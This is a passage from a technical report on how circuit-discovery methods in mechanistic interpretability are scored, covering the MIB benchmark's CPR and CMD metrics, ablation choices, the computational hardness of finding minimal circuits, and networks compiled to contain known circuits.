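Mueller and colleagues write that the best and worst possible values of CPR and CMD are hard to anticipate in a realistic network, so they cannot put either metric on a bounded scale without losing information. CMD cannot be negative, but no one knows how close to 0 it can get in a given model. CPR has no obvious upper limit. Knowing the true circuit would help, but *Can Graph Learning Learn Circuits?* (2026) finds no established way to obtain a unique or provably correct one for a real-world transformer, the type of network behind current language models.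 MIB therefore also includes a small network with a planted circuit.

MIB's leaderboard combines results from different models and tasks by passing each score through a sigmoid, a function that maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. This keeps one extreme result from dominating the average, but it doesn't rescale scores relative to a random score and a perfect score. A perfect CMD of 0 becomes 0.50, and a typical random score of 0.75 becomes 0.68.

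### Results on language models

The main methods in MIB differ in how they score edges. Edge activation patching replaces one edge's value at a time and measures the effect exactly. Edge attribution patching estimates all these effects at once from gradients. A variant uses integrated gradients, starting from the altered prompt instead of a blank input.

Researchers have since tested several other methods on the same benchmark. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (Arad, Belinkov and colleagues, 2025) describes a competition whose entries included averages of several methods' scores and better ways of choosing edges. Edin, Christensen and colleagues introduced GIM, which changes the gradient calculation to account for components that compensate for each other. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tests RelP, which treats the network's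 nonlinear steps as linear when computing gradients. The table gives the lowest CMD that any method achieved.

| Task | Model | Random circuits | Best in MIB | Best newer method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mary and John | GPT-2 small | 0.75 | 0.02 | 0.02 |
| Mary and John | Qwen-2.5 0.5B | 0.72 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| Mary and John | Gemma-2 2B | 0.69 | 0.03 | 0.04 |
| Mary and John | Llama-3.1 8B | 0.74 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
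| Arithmetic | Llama-3.1 8B | 0.75 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Colour questions | Qwen-2.5 0.5B | 0.73 | 0.05 | 0.04 |
| Colour questions | Gemma-2 2B | 0.68 | 0.06 | 0.03 |
| Colour questions | Llama-3.1 8B | 0.74 | 0.09 | 0.11 |
| Science questions (ARC Easy) | Gemma-2 2B | 0.68 | 0.04 | 0.03 |
| Science questions (ARC Easy) | Llama-3.1 8B | 0.74 | 0.11 | 0.15 |
| Science questions (ARC Challenge) | Llama-3.1 8B | 0.74 | 0.18 | 0.15 |

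The scores leave almost no room for improvement on the Mary-and-John task and arithmetic. They leave more on the science questions, where progress has been small. RelP's average CMD over the five Llama tasks is 0.08, the same as for plain edge attribution patching.

Differences of 0.01 mean little. Arad and colleagues say their results come from the private test set, but their figures for older methods match Mueller and colleagues' public-set results. On the private set, edge activation patching had already reached 0.01 on GPT-2, so the competition's 0.02 is not an improvement.

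Edge activation patching does not provide a reference optimum, even though it measures each edge's effect exactly. It scored 0.02 on GPT-2 but 0.49 on Qwen for the same task. One possible reason is that Mueller and colleagues ran this slow method on fewer examples. Another is that the effect of patching several edges together differs from the sum of their individual effects.

*Slaying the Hydra* (Vaidyanathan, Urbaniak and colleagues, 2026) gives an example of the second problem. In GPT-2, backup heads take over when the main heads that copy the right name are ablated. Ablating only the main heads has an effect of 0.14, compared with 0.74 for the backups. When the researchers hold selected later components at their original values so that they cannot compensate, the effect is 1.16 for the main heads and 0.60 for the backups.

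Choosing edges optimally does not solve this problem. Nikankin and colleagues use integer programming to find the connected circuit with the highest total edge score. This method achieves a higher total than the usual step-by-step selection but barely improves faithfulness. Combining it with their fixed share of helpful edges lowers CMD only from 0.0308 to 0.0294 on GPT-2 and raises it from 0.066 to 0.076 on Gemma. They conclude that the edge scores themselves are inaccurate.

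### When a higher score means a worse match

The choice between CPR and CMD can determine which method looks best. On GPT-2, uniform gradient sampling, which learns a set of edges that preserves the model's behaviour, has a CPR of 0.97, while edge activation patching has a CPR of 2.30. Their CMDs are almost the same, at 0.03 and 0.02. Uniform gradient sampling looks far worse on CPR only because its circuits don't exceed the model's performance.

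GIM shows a similar pattern. Its average CPR is 2.13, compared with 1.56 for the best older method and 0.27 for random circuits, but its average CMD of 0.07 only ties with that method. Edin, Christensen and colleagues suggest that GIM is better at distinguishing helpful components from harmful ones. That would raise CPR without improving CMD, because the selection for CMD ignores sign.

The most extreme case is MAttr, another recent method. Vaidyanathan and colleagues compared its published circuits with those from their own method, JuntaLearner, which scores sets of components together. Summed over twelve combinations of model and task, 1 − CMD was 9.1 for JuntaLearner and 1.0 for MAttr, so the average CMD was about 0.24 for JuntaLearner and 0.92 for MAttr. MAttr's average is worse than that of random circuits. On GPT-2, the logit difference of MAttr's circuits far exceeds the full model's,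 which raises CPR and worsens CMD.

CPR values from different papers are also hard to compare. Nikankin and colleagues report 5.45 for their method with Gemma on the Mary-and-John task, while Arad and colleagues list 3.01 for an entry from the same team. Different test sets are unlikely to explain the gap, because the CPR of the best older method differs by only 0.17 between the public and private sets.

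### How much weight small circuits get

The ten circuit sizes have very different weights in the final score, as calculated for this report. The trapezoidal rule weights each size by half the distance between its two neighbours, so the circuit with 50% of the edges has a weight of (1 − 0.2) / 2 = 0.40. The full model has a weight of 0.25, and the four sizes up to 1% have a combined weight of only 0.014. Circuits with more than a fifth of the edges cover 80% of the horizontal axis.

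Suppose a method's circuits recover nothing until they reach a certain size, and match the model exactly from then on.

| Smallest circuit that matches the model | CMD |
|---|---|
| 0.1% of edges | 0.000 |
| 1% | 0.007 |
| 2% | 0.014 |
| 5% | 0.034 |
| 10% | 0.074 |
| 20% | 0.149 |
| 50% | 0.349 |
| Full model only | 0.749 |

The last row shows a completely useless method. Its CMD is 0.75 rather than 1, and its CPR is 0.25 rather than 0, because the full model always matches itself. Random circuits on GPT-2 get exactly these scores, which suggests that a random half of the model's edges recovers almost nothing. On Gemma, random circuits have a CMD of about 0.68. If the difference from 0.75 comes only from the half-size circuits, their faithfulness is about 0.17.

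The random baseline in MIB scores close to an empty circuit, but a method can score worse. Information flow routes, a method that compares the vectors passed between components without ablating anything, has a CMD of 0.83 and a CPR of 0.09 on Llama's Mary-and-John task. A CPR below 0.25 means that some of its circuits push the model further towards the wrong answer than the empty circuit does.

A low CMD also doesn't show which circuit sizes work. A score of 0.03 is possible even if every circuit with up to 2% of the edges recovers nothing. RelP's 0.15 on ARC Challenge could come from circuits that fail completely at 10% of the edges and work perfectly at 20%, or from circuits that miss by about 20% at every size. Only the full curve distinguishes the two cases, and in the first, the circuits that work would be far too large for a person to understand.

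We also cannot tell whether 0.15 is a poor result. If the model needs a fifth of its edges for these questions, no method can do much better, but if 2% are enough, a better method could get close to 0.01. The answer depends on the size of the smallest faithful circuit, which attribution methods do not provide.

Vaidyanathan and colleagues also object to this weighting. They propose the circuit recognition score, which gives small circuits more weight by measuring size on a logarithmic scale. On a logarithmic scale from 0.1% to 100%, sizes up to 1% take up a third of the axis, compared with less than a hundredth on a linear scale. In one of their examples, from a test of subject-verb agreement, CPR and CMD are both better for circuits that start working only at larger sizes and then exceed the full model's performance, while the new score is better for circuits that already work at small sizes.

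### Several circuits can score 1

More than one circuit for the same task can have a faithfulness of 1. Niels and Iván give an example in which component A does half of a task, and either B₁ or B₂ can do the other half. B₁ normally suppresses B₂, which takes over only if B₁ is removed. The circuits {A, B₁}, {A, B₂} and {A, B₁, B₂} all have a faithfulness of 1.

A second test, completeness, separates them. It is the same ratio as faithfulness, but computed after ablating the circuit and keeping everything else. Arora and colleagues call a circuit perfect if its faithfulness is 1 and its completeness is 0. Ablating {A, B₁} leaves B₂, which still does half the task, so the completeness of {A, B₁} is 0.5. Only the circuit with all three components reaches 0. It is debatable whether a perfect circuit should include B₂, because the model doesn't normally use it. On a test of subject-verb agreement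 in Llama, Arora and colleagues get close to perfect on both measures with about 200 neurons.

Even this standard can favour the wrong components. Ablating a head that the model needs for all kinds of text would also destroy the model's performance on the task. Vaidyanathan and colleagues therefore subtract the average damage to other tasks from the damage to the task of interest. Under their measure, removing a perfect circuit destroys one ability and leaves the others intact.

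### How the ablation changes the score

A faithfulness score also depends on how researchers ablate the rest of the network. Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, list six choices:

- how finely to divide the model into components;
- whether to ablate components, edges or whole paths;
- which replacement value to use;
- whether to ablate at every word or only at specific positions;
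- whether to destroy information on the original prompt or restore it on an altered one;
- whether to ablate the circuit or everything else.

They examined seven earlier studies and found that no two made the same six choices.

Miller and colleagues' main example is the Mary-and-John circuit in GPT-2. Its discoverers reported that it recovers 87% of the model's logit difference when the heads outside the circuit are replaced with their average values. But they had described the circuit as a set of edges, and their test left many edges outside it intact. When Miller and colleagues ablated those edges instead, the circuit recovered nearly 150% of the logit difference. Scores were lower when they used values from a single other prompt instead of an average.

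The score also increased with the number of prompts in the average, and Miller and colleagues needed only about four to reproduce the 87%. They suspect that an average over a few prompts still pushes the model towards particular wrong names, while an average over many mostly removes information.

How researchers average the results can also change the score. The 87% is the circuit's average logit difference divided by the model's. Miller and colleagues prefer to compute the ratio for each prompt and then average the ratios. Suppose the model's logit differences on two prompts are 4 and 1, and the circuit's are 4 and 3. The first method gives 3.5/2.5, or 140%, and the second gives (100% + 300%) / 2, or 200%.

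Under both methods, errors on different prompts can cancel out, so a circuit that recovers 0% on one prompt and 200% on another can average 100%. In Miller and colleagues' tests, few prompts came close to 100%, and some exceeded 10,000%. A measure based on the error for each prompt, such as Shi and colleagues' average squared difference, avoids this problem.

The baseline score with everything ablated also depends on the type of ablation. Miller and colleagues also tested a circuit that recalls which of three sports an athlete plays. Replacing all activations with averages gives 33% accuracy, the same as guessing. Replacing them with activations from a prompt about another athlete gives 0%, because these lead the model to name a different sport. The circuit's accuracy also fell to zero under the second type of ablation. Its discoverers wanted to locate where the model recalls the fact, not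 to find a complete circuit, so this result does not refute their work.

Miller and colleagues conclude that the choice of ablation partly defines the task. If a circuit should include the part of the model that makes it produce a name at all, they suggest replacing activations outside the circuit with zeros. If the circuit only needs to select the right name, averages over similar prompts are better, because they preserve whatever those prompts have in common.

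Niels and Iván's post gives a simple case in which the choice of replacement values matters. One component does the whole task, and two others always output −1 and +1, which cancel out. If components outside the circuit are replaced with zeros, a circuit that includes only one of the two constants fails. If they are replaced with their values from other prompts, the missing constant keeps its value and the circuit works.

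Miller and colleagues found the same effect in tiny networks compiled from a known program. An earlier study had defined the correct circuits by replacing activations with zeros but searched for them by replacing activations with values from other prompts, and its three search algorithms did fairly poorly. When Miller and colleagues used the same ablation for both steps and changed two of the algorithms to ablate edges, all three found the correct circuits exactly.

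### The replacement that does the least harm

Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, propose a way to choose the replacement value. They point out that ablation can do damage both by deleting information the model needs and by passing wrong information, such as a different name, to the rest of the model. Only damage from the deletion shows that a component matters.

Their method, optimal ablation, replaces a component's value with the constant that does the least harm:

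$$a^*=\arg\min_a\ \mathbb{E}_x\,L\bigl(M_A(x,a),\,M(x)\bigr)$$

Here $M_A(x,a)$ is the model's output on prompt *x* when component *A* has the value *a*, and *L* measures how far that output is from the normal output $M(x)$. There is no formula for $a^*$, so Li and Janson find it by gradient descent, usually starting from the component's average value.

No replacement chosen independently of the prompt can have a lower expected loss than the best constant. The expected loss of a random replacement is an average over the losses of different constants, and none of these is lower than the loss of the best constant. This proof covers zeros, averages and values from randomly chosen prompts. It does not cover values from altered prompts like those in MIB, because these prompts share most of their words with the original and can reveal information about it.

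For the typical component of GPT-2 on the Mary-and-John task, optimal ablation causes 33% as much loss as using averages, 18% as much as using random prompts and 11% as much as using zeros. Li and Janson infer that most of the damage from the older methods comes from the misleading values they insert into the model.

The choice of ablation method also changes how good a circuit of a given size can be. With 1,000 edges, the best circuits with optimal ablation have a loss 32% lower than the best with altered prompts, 62% lower than with averages and 88% lower than with random prompts.

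The choice of ablation also affects how good published circuits look. Under ablations other than optimal ablation, Li and Janson found circuits with fewer edges than the hand-built Mary-and-John circuit and a loss 84–85% lower, which makes the published circuit look poor. Under optimal ablation, the best circuit of the same size has a loss only 29% lower. For the circuit that completes date ranges, the reductions are 70–84% under the other ablations and 42% under optimal ablation.

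Li and Janson take this as evidence for their method, since the people who built these circuits studied the model closely and probably found the important parts. The argument is reasonable, but it assumes that the hand-built circuits are nearly right, which is what a faithfulness score should test. The trained constants may also raise a circuit's score. They carry no information about the individual prompt, but they can push the rest of the model toward predicting a name as the next word, so a circuit can score well without the components that normally do this.

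Optimal ablation gives the bottom of the scale a clear meaning. In the empty circuit, every component is constant, so the model gives the same answer to every prompt. The optimal constants make this the best single answer the model can produce, so any improvement must come from information that passes through the circuit.

MIB's results show the effect of using one ablation to find a circuit and another to score it. Mueller and colleagues found circuits using edge attribution patching with a version of optimal ablation that takes less compute, then scored them using altered prompts, as they do for every method. For GPT-2 on the Mary-and-John task, the CMD was 0.30, compared with 0.03 when they used altered prompts for both steps.

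## Exact search for the smallest faithful circuit

Whether a CMD of 0.15 is a poor result depends on how small a faithful circuit can be for that model and task. Finding the smallest one is an optimization problem. Let *G* be the full network, *C* a circuit inside it and |*C*| the number of components or connections in the circuit. A faithfulness predicate Φ is a test that each circuit either passes or fails, such as "the faithfulness ratio is between 0.9 and 1.1". The problem is then

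$$\min_{C\subseteq G}|C|\quad\text{subject to}\quad \Phi(C)=\text{true}$$

Any faithful circuit gives an upper bound on this minimum. Proving that a circuit is the smallest is much harder, because the proof has to rule out every smaller one. Checking every subset of the words in a short sentence is feasible, but a network with only 34 neurons has about 17 billion subsets of neurons. The number of subsets of GPT-2 small's roughly 32,000 connections has more than 9,600 digits.

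### What the hardness results rule out

Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham (2024), in *The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability*, studied whether an algorithm could avoid checking all these circuits in multilayer perceptrons, which are networks of successive layers of neurons and also form part of every transformer. They proved that the simplest version of the problem, deciding whether some circuit within a size limit gives the same output as the full network on a single input, is NP-complete. It is easy to check a proposed circuit by running it once, but no known algorithm always finds a circuit that meets these conditions in a time that grows moderately with the size of the network, and most computer scientists believe that none exists.

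The problem becomes harder if the circuit must match the network on every possible input. Even checking one circuit is then difficult, because a network with 100 yes-or-no inputs has about 10<sup>30</sup> possible combinations of input values. This version belongs to a complexity class above NP. One can efficiently translate the single-input version into a standard logic problem for which good solvers exist, but the all-inputs version has no such translation. Adolfi and colleagues suggest that this partly explains why some circuits match the model on the tested inputs and fail on others.

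Under standard assumptions, no fast algorithm can guarantee finding a faithful circuit even within a fixed number of neurons of the smallest one. This is also true for shallow networks. Counting the faithful circuits is intractable too, so it is hard to know how likely a heuristic is to find one by chance.

These worst-case results rule out a fast method that is guaranteed to work on every network. However, trained networks may be easier than the ones used in the proofs, and a slow method can still succeed on a small network. The results also do not establish how far any particular heuristic is from the optimum.

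### Four kinds of minimal circuit

Researchers often call a circuit minimal without showing that it is the smallest. In *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability*, Hadad, Katz and Bassan (2026) distinguish four meanings of "minimal", from weakest to strongest, all of which require the circuit to be faithful.

- In a quasi-minimal circuit, there is at least one component whose removal breaks faithfulness.
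- In a locally minimal circuit, removing any single component breaks it.
- In a subset-minimal circuit, removing any group of components breaks it.
- A cardinally minimal circuit has the fewest components of all faithful circuits.

Only the last kind solves the optimization problem. A binary search over 34 neurons finds the first kind in about six tests, but this kind guarantees very little.

A small example, which is not from the paper, shows the differences. A network has five components, A to E. The task requires A and either B or both C and D. E does nothing.

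| Circuit | Strongest property |
|---|---|
| A, B, C, D, E | Quasi-minimal, because removing A breaks it |
| A, C, D | Subset-minimal |
| A, B | Cardinally minimal |

The whole network counts as quasi-minimal even though it contains a useless component. The usual greedy method, which tries to remove each component in turn, finds a smaller circuit, but the result depends on the order. If it tries to remove B first, it succeeds because C and D can replace B, and it ends with A, C and D. If it starts from E and works backwards, it ends with A and B.

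Locally minimal circuits can contain parts that cancel out. In one of Hadad and colleagues' examples, two units produce the same value and the network subtracts one from the other. Removing either unit alone changes the output, but removing both does not. This cannot happen if faithfulness is monotonic, meaning that adding components to a faithful circuit never makes it unfaithful. Greedy removal then always ends at a subset-minimal circuit.

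The usual faithfulness ratio is not monotonic. In the earlier toy model with components P, Q, R and N, the circuit containing only P has a faithfulness of 1.00, and adding N lowers it to 0.25. Hadad and colleagues therefore use a stricter predicate, which requires the circuit's output to stay close to the full network's for every input in a small neighbourhood, such as all images in which no pixel differs from the original by more than 0.01. This must hold for all values that the components outside the circuit could take on inputs from a second neighbourhood at least as large as the first.

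Under this predicate, adding a component to the circuit can only narrow the possibilities, because the values it takes inside the circuit were already among those it could take outside. The argument assumes that the network can produce any combination of values that its components can take separately. This may not hold in a real network, where all the neurons depend on the same input.

### A lower bound on circuit size

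With a monotonic predicate, one can prove that a circuit is the smallest without testing every smaller one. The method finds blocking sets, which are groups of components whose removal from the full network breaks faithfulness. Every faithful circuit must contain at least one member of every blocking set. If it contained none of a set's members, removing that set would leave the circuit intact, and by monotonicity the remaining network would be faithful too.

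A hitting set contains at least one member of each blocking set. Since every faithful circuit is a hitting set, no faithful circuit is smaller than the smallest hitting set. This is true even if the search has found only some of the blocking sets. If the smallest hitting set is faithful, it is a cardinally minimal circuit.

In the five-component example, the search first removes single components and then pairs.

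| Sets removed so far | Blocking sets found | Smallest hitting set | Faithful? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single components | {A} | {A} | No |
| Single components and pairs | {A}, {B, C}, {B, D} | {A, B} | Yes |

The first round proves only that a faithful circuit needs at least one component. The second raises the bound to two, and the search can stop because {A, B} passes the test. The greedy result of A, C and D therefore has one component too many. Finding the smallest hitting set is NP-complete as well, but existing solvers can often find one in practice.

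### Results on small image networks

Hadad and colleagues tested their predicate on four networks. The MNIST network classifies handwritten digits and has 34 neurons, including the ten outputs. The other three process photographs, traffic signs and runway images, and their circuits consist of convolutional filters, which are small pattern detectors applied across the image. To check a circuit, the researchers attached a copy of it to the full network and used a verifier, a program that proves limits on a network's output over a continuous range of inputs.

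The next table compares greedy circuits checked only on sampled images with greedy circuits proved to work throughout the neighbourhood. For this comparison, the researchers set components outside the circuit to zero. Sizes and times are averages.

| Network | Components | Size, sampled check | Share that hold throughout the neighbourhood | Size, proved | Time, proved (seconds) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
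| CIFAR-10 (photographs) | 72 | 16.5 | 46.5% | 19.2 | 2,971 |
| MNIST (digits) | 34 | 12.6 | 19.2% | 15.8 | 612 |
| GTSRB (traffic signs) | 48 | 28.9 | 27.6% | 29.6 | 991 |
| TaxiNet (runways) | 8 | 5.8 | 9.5% | 6.8 | 180 |

The sampled check took less than half a second on every network. Its circuits are slightly smaller, but most of them fail somewhere in the neighbourhood, so their size is too low a reference point for anyone who needs the stronger guarantee.

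The size of a circuit also depends on the exact requirements, so a circuit is the smallest only for a particular set of requirements. On MNIST, enlarging the neighbourhood from 0.005 to 0.05 raised the average size of the proved circuits from 14.5 to 28.8 neurons. Raising the allowed difference in output from 0.5 to 3.0 reduced the average size from 22.0 to 12.3.

In a separate experiment on 50 MNIST images, Hadad and colleagues computed the lower bound from blocking sets of up to three neurons. This requires at most 6,579 removals per image, compared with 17 billion possible circuits. No faithful circuit was smaller than its bound, as the theory predicts for a monotonic predicate. Greedy circuits matched the bound "in some runs", though Hadad and colleagues do not report how many, and some hitting sets passed the faithfulness test. This proves that those circuits and hitting sets are optimal.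 The hitting-set search was the slowest of the three methods they compared, and the times in the table are for greedy removal only.

For one image, the smallest circuit was empty. The replacement values come from images almost identical to the original, so components outside the circuit keep nearly their normal values, and an empty circuit can pass the test if small changes to the image barely affect the output. These circuits therefore show which neurons the network needs to respond correctly to small changes in one image, not everything it needs to recognize the digit. Their sizes are not comparable with those of circuits tested on very different replacement values.

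### Fast methods on GPT-2

Nobody has proved a useful lower bound for circuits in a language model the size of GPT-2. The best reference points are the smallest circuits that anyone has found. Khadka (2026), in *MechRL*, compared three ways of finding them in GPT-2 small:

- ACDC, a greedy search that tests each connection by ablating it and removes those with little effect;
- edge attribution patching with integrated gradients, which adds the connections with the highest scores;
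- a new method that uses reinforcement learning to train a single policy for removing connections, which can then be reused on new tasks.

The table gives the number of connections each method needed to reach a faithfulness of about 0.9. Faithfulness here measures how closely the circuit's predicted probabilities match the model's, on a scale where the empty circuit scores 0 and the full model scores 1. For the attribution method, the table shows the better of two versions.

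| Task | ACDC | Attribution | Learned policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mary and John | 211 | 1,000 | 1,123 |
| Later year in a date range | 84 | 100 | 464 |
| Python documentation | 502 | 2,000 | 725 |
| Gendered pronouns | 67 | 100 | 390 |
| Subject-verb agreement | 163 | 700 | 440 |
| Acronyms | 103 | 100 | 445 |
| Simple syllogism | 108 | Not reached with 3,000 | 290 |
| Opposite syllogism | 155 | 2,000 | 700 |
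| Capital cities | Not reached | 3,000 | 650 |
| Multiple choice | 217 | 2,000 | 700 |

Attribution comes close to ACDC on three tasks, but on five others its circuits are 4 to 13 times as large. The learned policy's circuits are 1.4 to 5.8 times as large as ACDC's on the nine tasks where ACDC succeeds. Some of this gap comes from small differences in faithfulness. On date ranges, for example, the policy's circuit scores 0.98 and ACDC's 0.94. The policy also chooses from only the 3,000 connections that the attribution method selects in advance.

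ACDC's circuits are not necessarily the smallest either. On acronyms, attribution found a faithful circuit with three fewer connections, and on capital cities ACDC never got above 0.72, while the other two methods reached at least 0.89. As in the five-component example, greedy removal can make a bad choice early on, so the true gaps may be larger than those in the table.

The smaller circuits also take many model runs to find. ACDC ran the model between 3,400 and 20,000 times per task, while attribution needs almost no extra runs once it has computed the scores. The policy needs about 2,500 runs per task, after about 600,000 for training and another 40,000 to adapt it to each new task. Khadka claims only that a model can learn a search procedure that transfers to new tasks, not that this reduces total compute.

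CMD gives small circuits little weight, so these differences in size would barely change it. If one Mary-and-John circuit recovered nothing below 211 connections and everything above, and the other did the same at 1,000, their CMDs would be about 0.007 and 0.031, even though the second circuit is almost five times as large.

### Many perfect circuits in one small network

An exact search may also find that many different circuits are equally good. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) trained a network small enough that they could check every circuit. It computes XOR, which is 1 if exactly one of its two inputs is 1, using two hidden layers of three neurons each and 18 connections in total.

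The researchers ran each possible circuit on its own, without the rest of the network, and found 85 that always gave the right answer. They then looked for ways to interpret each circuit as a combination of logic gates, such as AND and OR. An interpretation was valid if the activations of every neuron in the circuit could be divided into 0s and 1s that matched its gate. The 85 circuits had an average of 535.8 valid interpretations each, or about 45,500 in total.

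Starting from the algorithm instead of the circuit did not solve the problem. Méloux and colleagues chose two logical formulas for XOR and searched for neurons that could represent their intermediate steps. To test a match, they swapped in values from other inputs and checked whether the network's output changed as the formula predicted. Both formulas had matches that passed this test perfectly, 159 in total.

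The median number of circuit interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000 as the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, and no network had exactly one interpretation. Training a network on several logic gates at once reduced the number, but only up to four gates. In a larger network that distinguishes handwritten 0s from 1s, the final layers alone contained 3,209 valid circuits.

Some of these counts come from a lenient test, in which a circuit only had to give the right answers and could produce quite different output values from the full network. Many perfect circuits may also contain unnecessary parts, as the whole network does in the five-component example. Requiring the smallest circuit would exclude many of these circuits, but Méloux and colleagues found that simplicity did not single out one explanation. They also question whether a completely different explanation should be rejected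 because it uses one more neuron.

No circuit can have an error below zero, so the ceiling remains valid even when many explanations reach it. But reaching it does not show that a method has found the mechanism. If two methods return different perfect circuits, they get the same score, so it can't be used to choose between them. Scoring circuits by how many connections they share with one perfect reference circuit would also be a mistake, because an equally faithful circuit could score badly.

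Méloux and colleagues discuss whether this matters. Someone who only wants to predict or control the model may be satisfied with any explanation that lets them do so. Someone who wants to know how the model works needs stricter criteria, such as requiring the explanation to account for all of the network's internal states and give a causal reason for each component it leaves out.

### Different circuits can perform the same computation

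Two circuits with different connections can represent the same mechanism. Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* on five Pythia models with 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters. The models had to copy a word from earlier in the prompt, such as producing D after "A B C D … A B C". The researchers used ACDC to extract 75 circuits from prompts with rarer or more common words, with repeated samples of each type.

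In the largest model, only 21–27% of connections appeared in all three circuits extracted from the same type of prompt. Yet a circuit extracted from one sample had 99.0–101.7% of its original accuracy on another sample.

Connections found for only one type of prompt were not specialized for it either. Adding them to the connections shared by all types improved accuracy on other types of prompt by 81–97% as much as on their own type. The tests did detect real differences in small transformers trained to follow two different rules. For the Pythia models, they could miss advantages smaller than about 1 to 3 percentage points. They also cannot detect specialization within a component or at particular word positions.

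In the five-component example, the circuits {A, B} and {A, C, D} do the same job by different routes, but they share only A, which is not enough on its own. Similarly, the connections common to all five types of prompt recovered only 14% of the circuit's accuracy in the largest Pythia model, while those common to at least three types recovered at least 99% in every model except the smallest. Makou and colleagues therefore recommend extracting circuits several times, keeping the connections that appear in most runs, and comparing circuits by what they do rather than by how much they overlap.

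This is a good reply to the claim that every new circuit is a new mechanism, but it only partly answers Méloux and colleagues. Two circuits can work equally well on the same prompts and still use different algorithms. Makou and colleagues also swapped internal activations between prompts with rare and common words, and in all but the smallest model the output followed the swapped activations at least 94% of the time. This is strong evidence that those models handle both kinds of word in the same way, but it does not show that the computation has only one valid interpretation.

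### Proving how accurate a model is

Another exact approach measures an explanation by what one can prove with it. In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) trained 151 one-layer transformers to read four numbers from 0 to 63 and return the largest. There are 16.8 million possible inputs, few enough to prove a model's exact accuracy by running it on all of them. This brute-force proof gives an average accuracy of 99.92% across the models, which is the highest average any other proof could establish.

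A proof based on the mechanism can be much shorter. Gross and colleagues found that the models attend far more to larger numbers and copy the numbers they attend to. Their "cubic" proof splits the model into a part that directs attention, a part that copies numbers and a direct path from input to output. It then checks only inputs with at most three different numbers. If the model gets all the simple inputs relevant to a more complicated one right, it must get that one right too.

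Even shorter proofs approximate the attention part by its main pattern, a preference for larger numbers, and assume the worst case for everything else. That assumption is the opposite of optimal ablation, which replaces a component with the value that does the least harm. The table gives the average accuracy each proof guarantees and the approximate number of arithmetic operations it requires.

| Proof | Operations | Guaranteed accuracy |
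|---|---|---|
| Brute force | 140 trillion | 99.92% |
| Cubic | 34 million | 95.31% |
| Simplified attention, better error bound | 4 million | 67.5% |
| Simplified attention, basic error bound | 4 million | 28.4% |

The cubic proof takes about four million times less computation than brute force, and the accuracy it guarantees is less than five percentage points lower. But guaranteed accuracy is not enough to judge an explanation, because brute force achieves the highest possible guarantee without any understanding of the model. One has to compare proofs that take similar amounts of computation, or look at how much of the model each proof leaves unexplained. By Gross and colleagues' measure, brute force leaves about a billion values to find by observation, and the cubic proof leaves about 16,000.

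Among proofs that use the simplified attention, the guaranteed accuracy tended to be higher for models in which the simplification was more accurate, which supports using the guarantee as a measure of faithfulness. But the last two rows of the table use the same simplification at about the same cost, and the guarantee rises from 28.4% to 67.5% only because the leftover errors are bounded more tightly. When Gross and colleagues instead simplified each of the matrices behind the attention pattern separately, the worst-case errors multiplied until the proof guaranteed almost nothing, even though the actual errors were small. A low guarantee may therefore come from a weak proof rather than a wrong explanation.

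## Networks built to contain a known circuit

When a search returns 85 perfect circuits, researchers cannot look up which one the network uses. They can avoid this by choosing a circuit first and building a network that contains it. That circuit becomes the reference optimum, and a discovery method's score shows how much of it the method found.

### Compiling a program into weights

The most direct way to build such a network is to translate a program into the weights of a transformer. *Tracr* (Lindner, Kramár and colleagues, 2023) presents a compiler that does this for RASP, a small programming language whose instructions match the parts of a transformer. Some instructions act on each position of the input separately, as MLP layers do, and others combine information from several positions, as attention heads do.

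Their main example computes, at each position, the fraction of letters so far that are "x". The first instruction marks every "x" with 1 and every other letter with 0. The second averages the marks from the first position up to the current one.

| Input | x | a | c | x |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mark | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Fraction so far | 1 | 1/2 | 1/3 | 1/2 |

The compiler builds a graph of the program's steps and works out which values each step can produce. It turns each step into a component and places each component in a layer after the components it depends on. It gives every variable its own dimensions in the vector passed between layers, then writes out the weights.

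For this program, the vector has 14 dimensions. Twelve hold the input, one holds the mark and one holds the fraction. An MLP layer reads the letter and writes the mark. In the next layer, an attention head gives equal weight to every position up to the current one, so its output is the average of their marks. The attention layer before these two layers and the MLP layer after them do nothing. The true circuit therefore runs from the input through one MLP layer and one attention head to the output.

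Compiled networks look very different from trained ones because most of their weights and activations are zero. Lindner and colleagues tried to make them more natural by compressing the vector into fewer dimensions. They trained the compression to preserve the final output and the output of every layer. The fraction program worked about as well with 6 dimensions as with 14.

A compressed version of a network compiled from a sorting program also stayed almost perfectly accurate, but its layer outputs had an average cosine similarity of only about 0.8 with those of the original. The original network used a separate dimension for each position an item could move to, while the compressed one seemed to store the position as a single number. The program therefore no longer described exactly how the compressed network sorted.

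### Training a network to follow a program

Interchange intervention training, which Geiger and colleagues introduced in 2022, trains an ordinary network to follow a chosen causal model, such as a compiled program. It uses a form of activation patching in which the network runs on a base input while one component takes the value it would have on a second input, the source. Training makes the same swap in the causal model and penalizes any difference between the two outputs.

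Take "xacx" as the base and "aaxa" as the source, whose marks are 0, 0, 1, 0. If the program receives these marks while it reads "xacx", it outputs 0, 0, 1/3 and 1/4. The network must do the same when the component assigned to the marks takes its value from "aaxa". A network that computes the right fractions by some other route would fail this test. The loss is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{IIT}}=\sum_{b,s}\mathrm{Loss}\bigl(H_{V\leftarrow s}(b),\;N_{\Pi(V)\leftarrow s}(b)\bigr)$$

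Here *H* is the program, *N* the network, *V* a variable in the program and Π(*V*) the components assigned to *V*. The arrow means that *V* takes its value from the source *s* while the rest of the model processes the base *b*.

Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues (2024) point out in *INTERPBENCH* that this training never swaps components outside the planned circuit, so those components can do part of the computation. Suppose the task is to compute 3*x* + 2. The planned component outputs *x*, a component outside the circuit reads that value and doubles it, and the network adds the two together plus 2. With a base input of 1 and a source input of 5, swapping the planned component gives 5 + 10 + 2 = 17, as the program requires. The loss is zero even though most of the computation happens outside the circuit.

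Their remedy, Strict IIT, adds a second loss:

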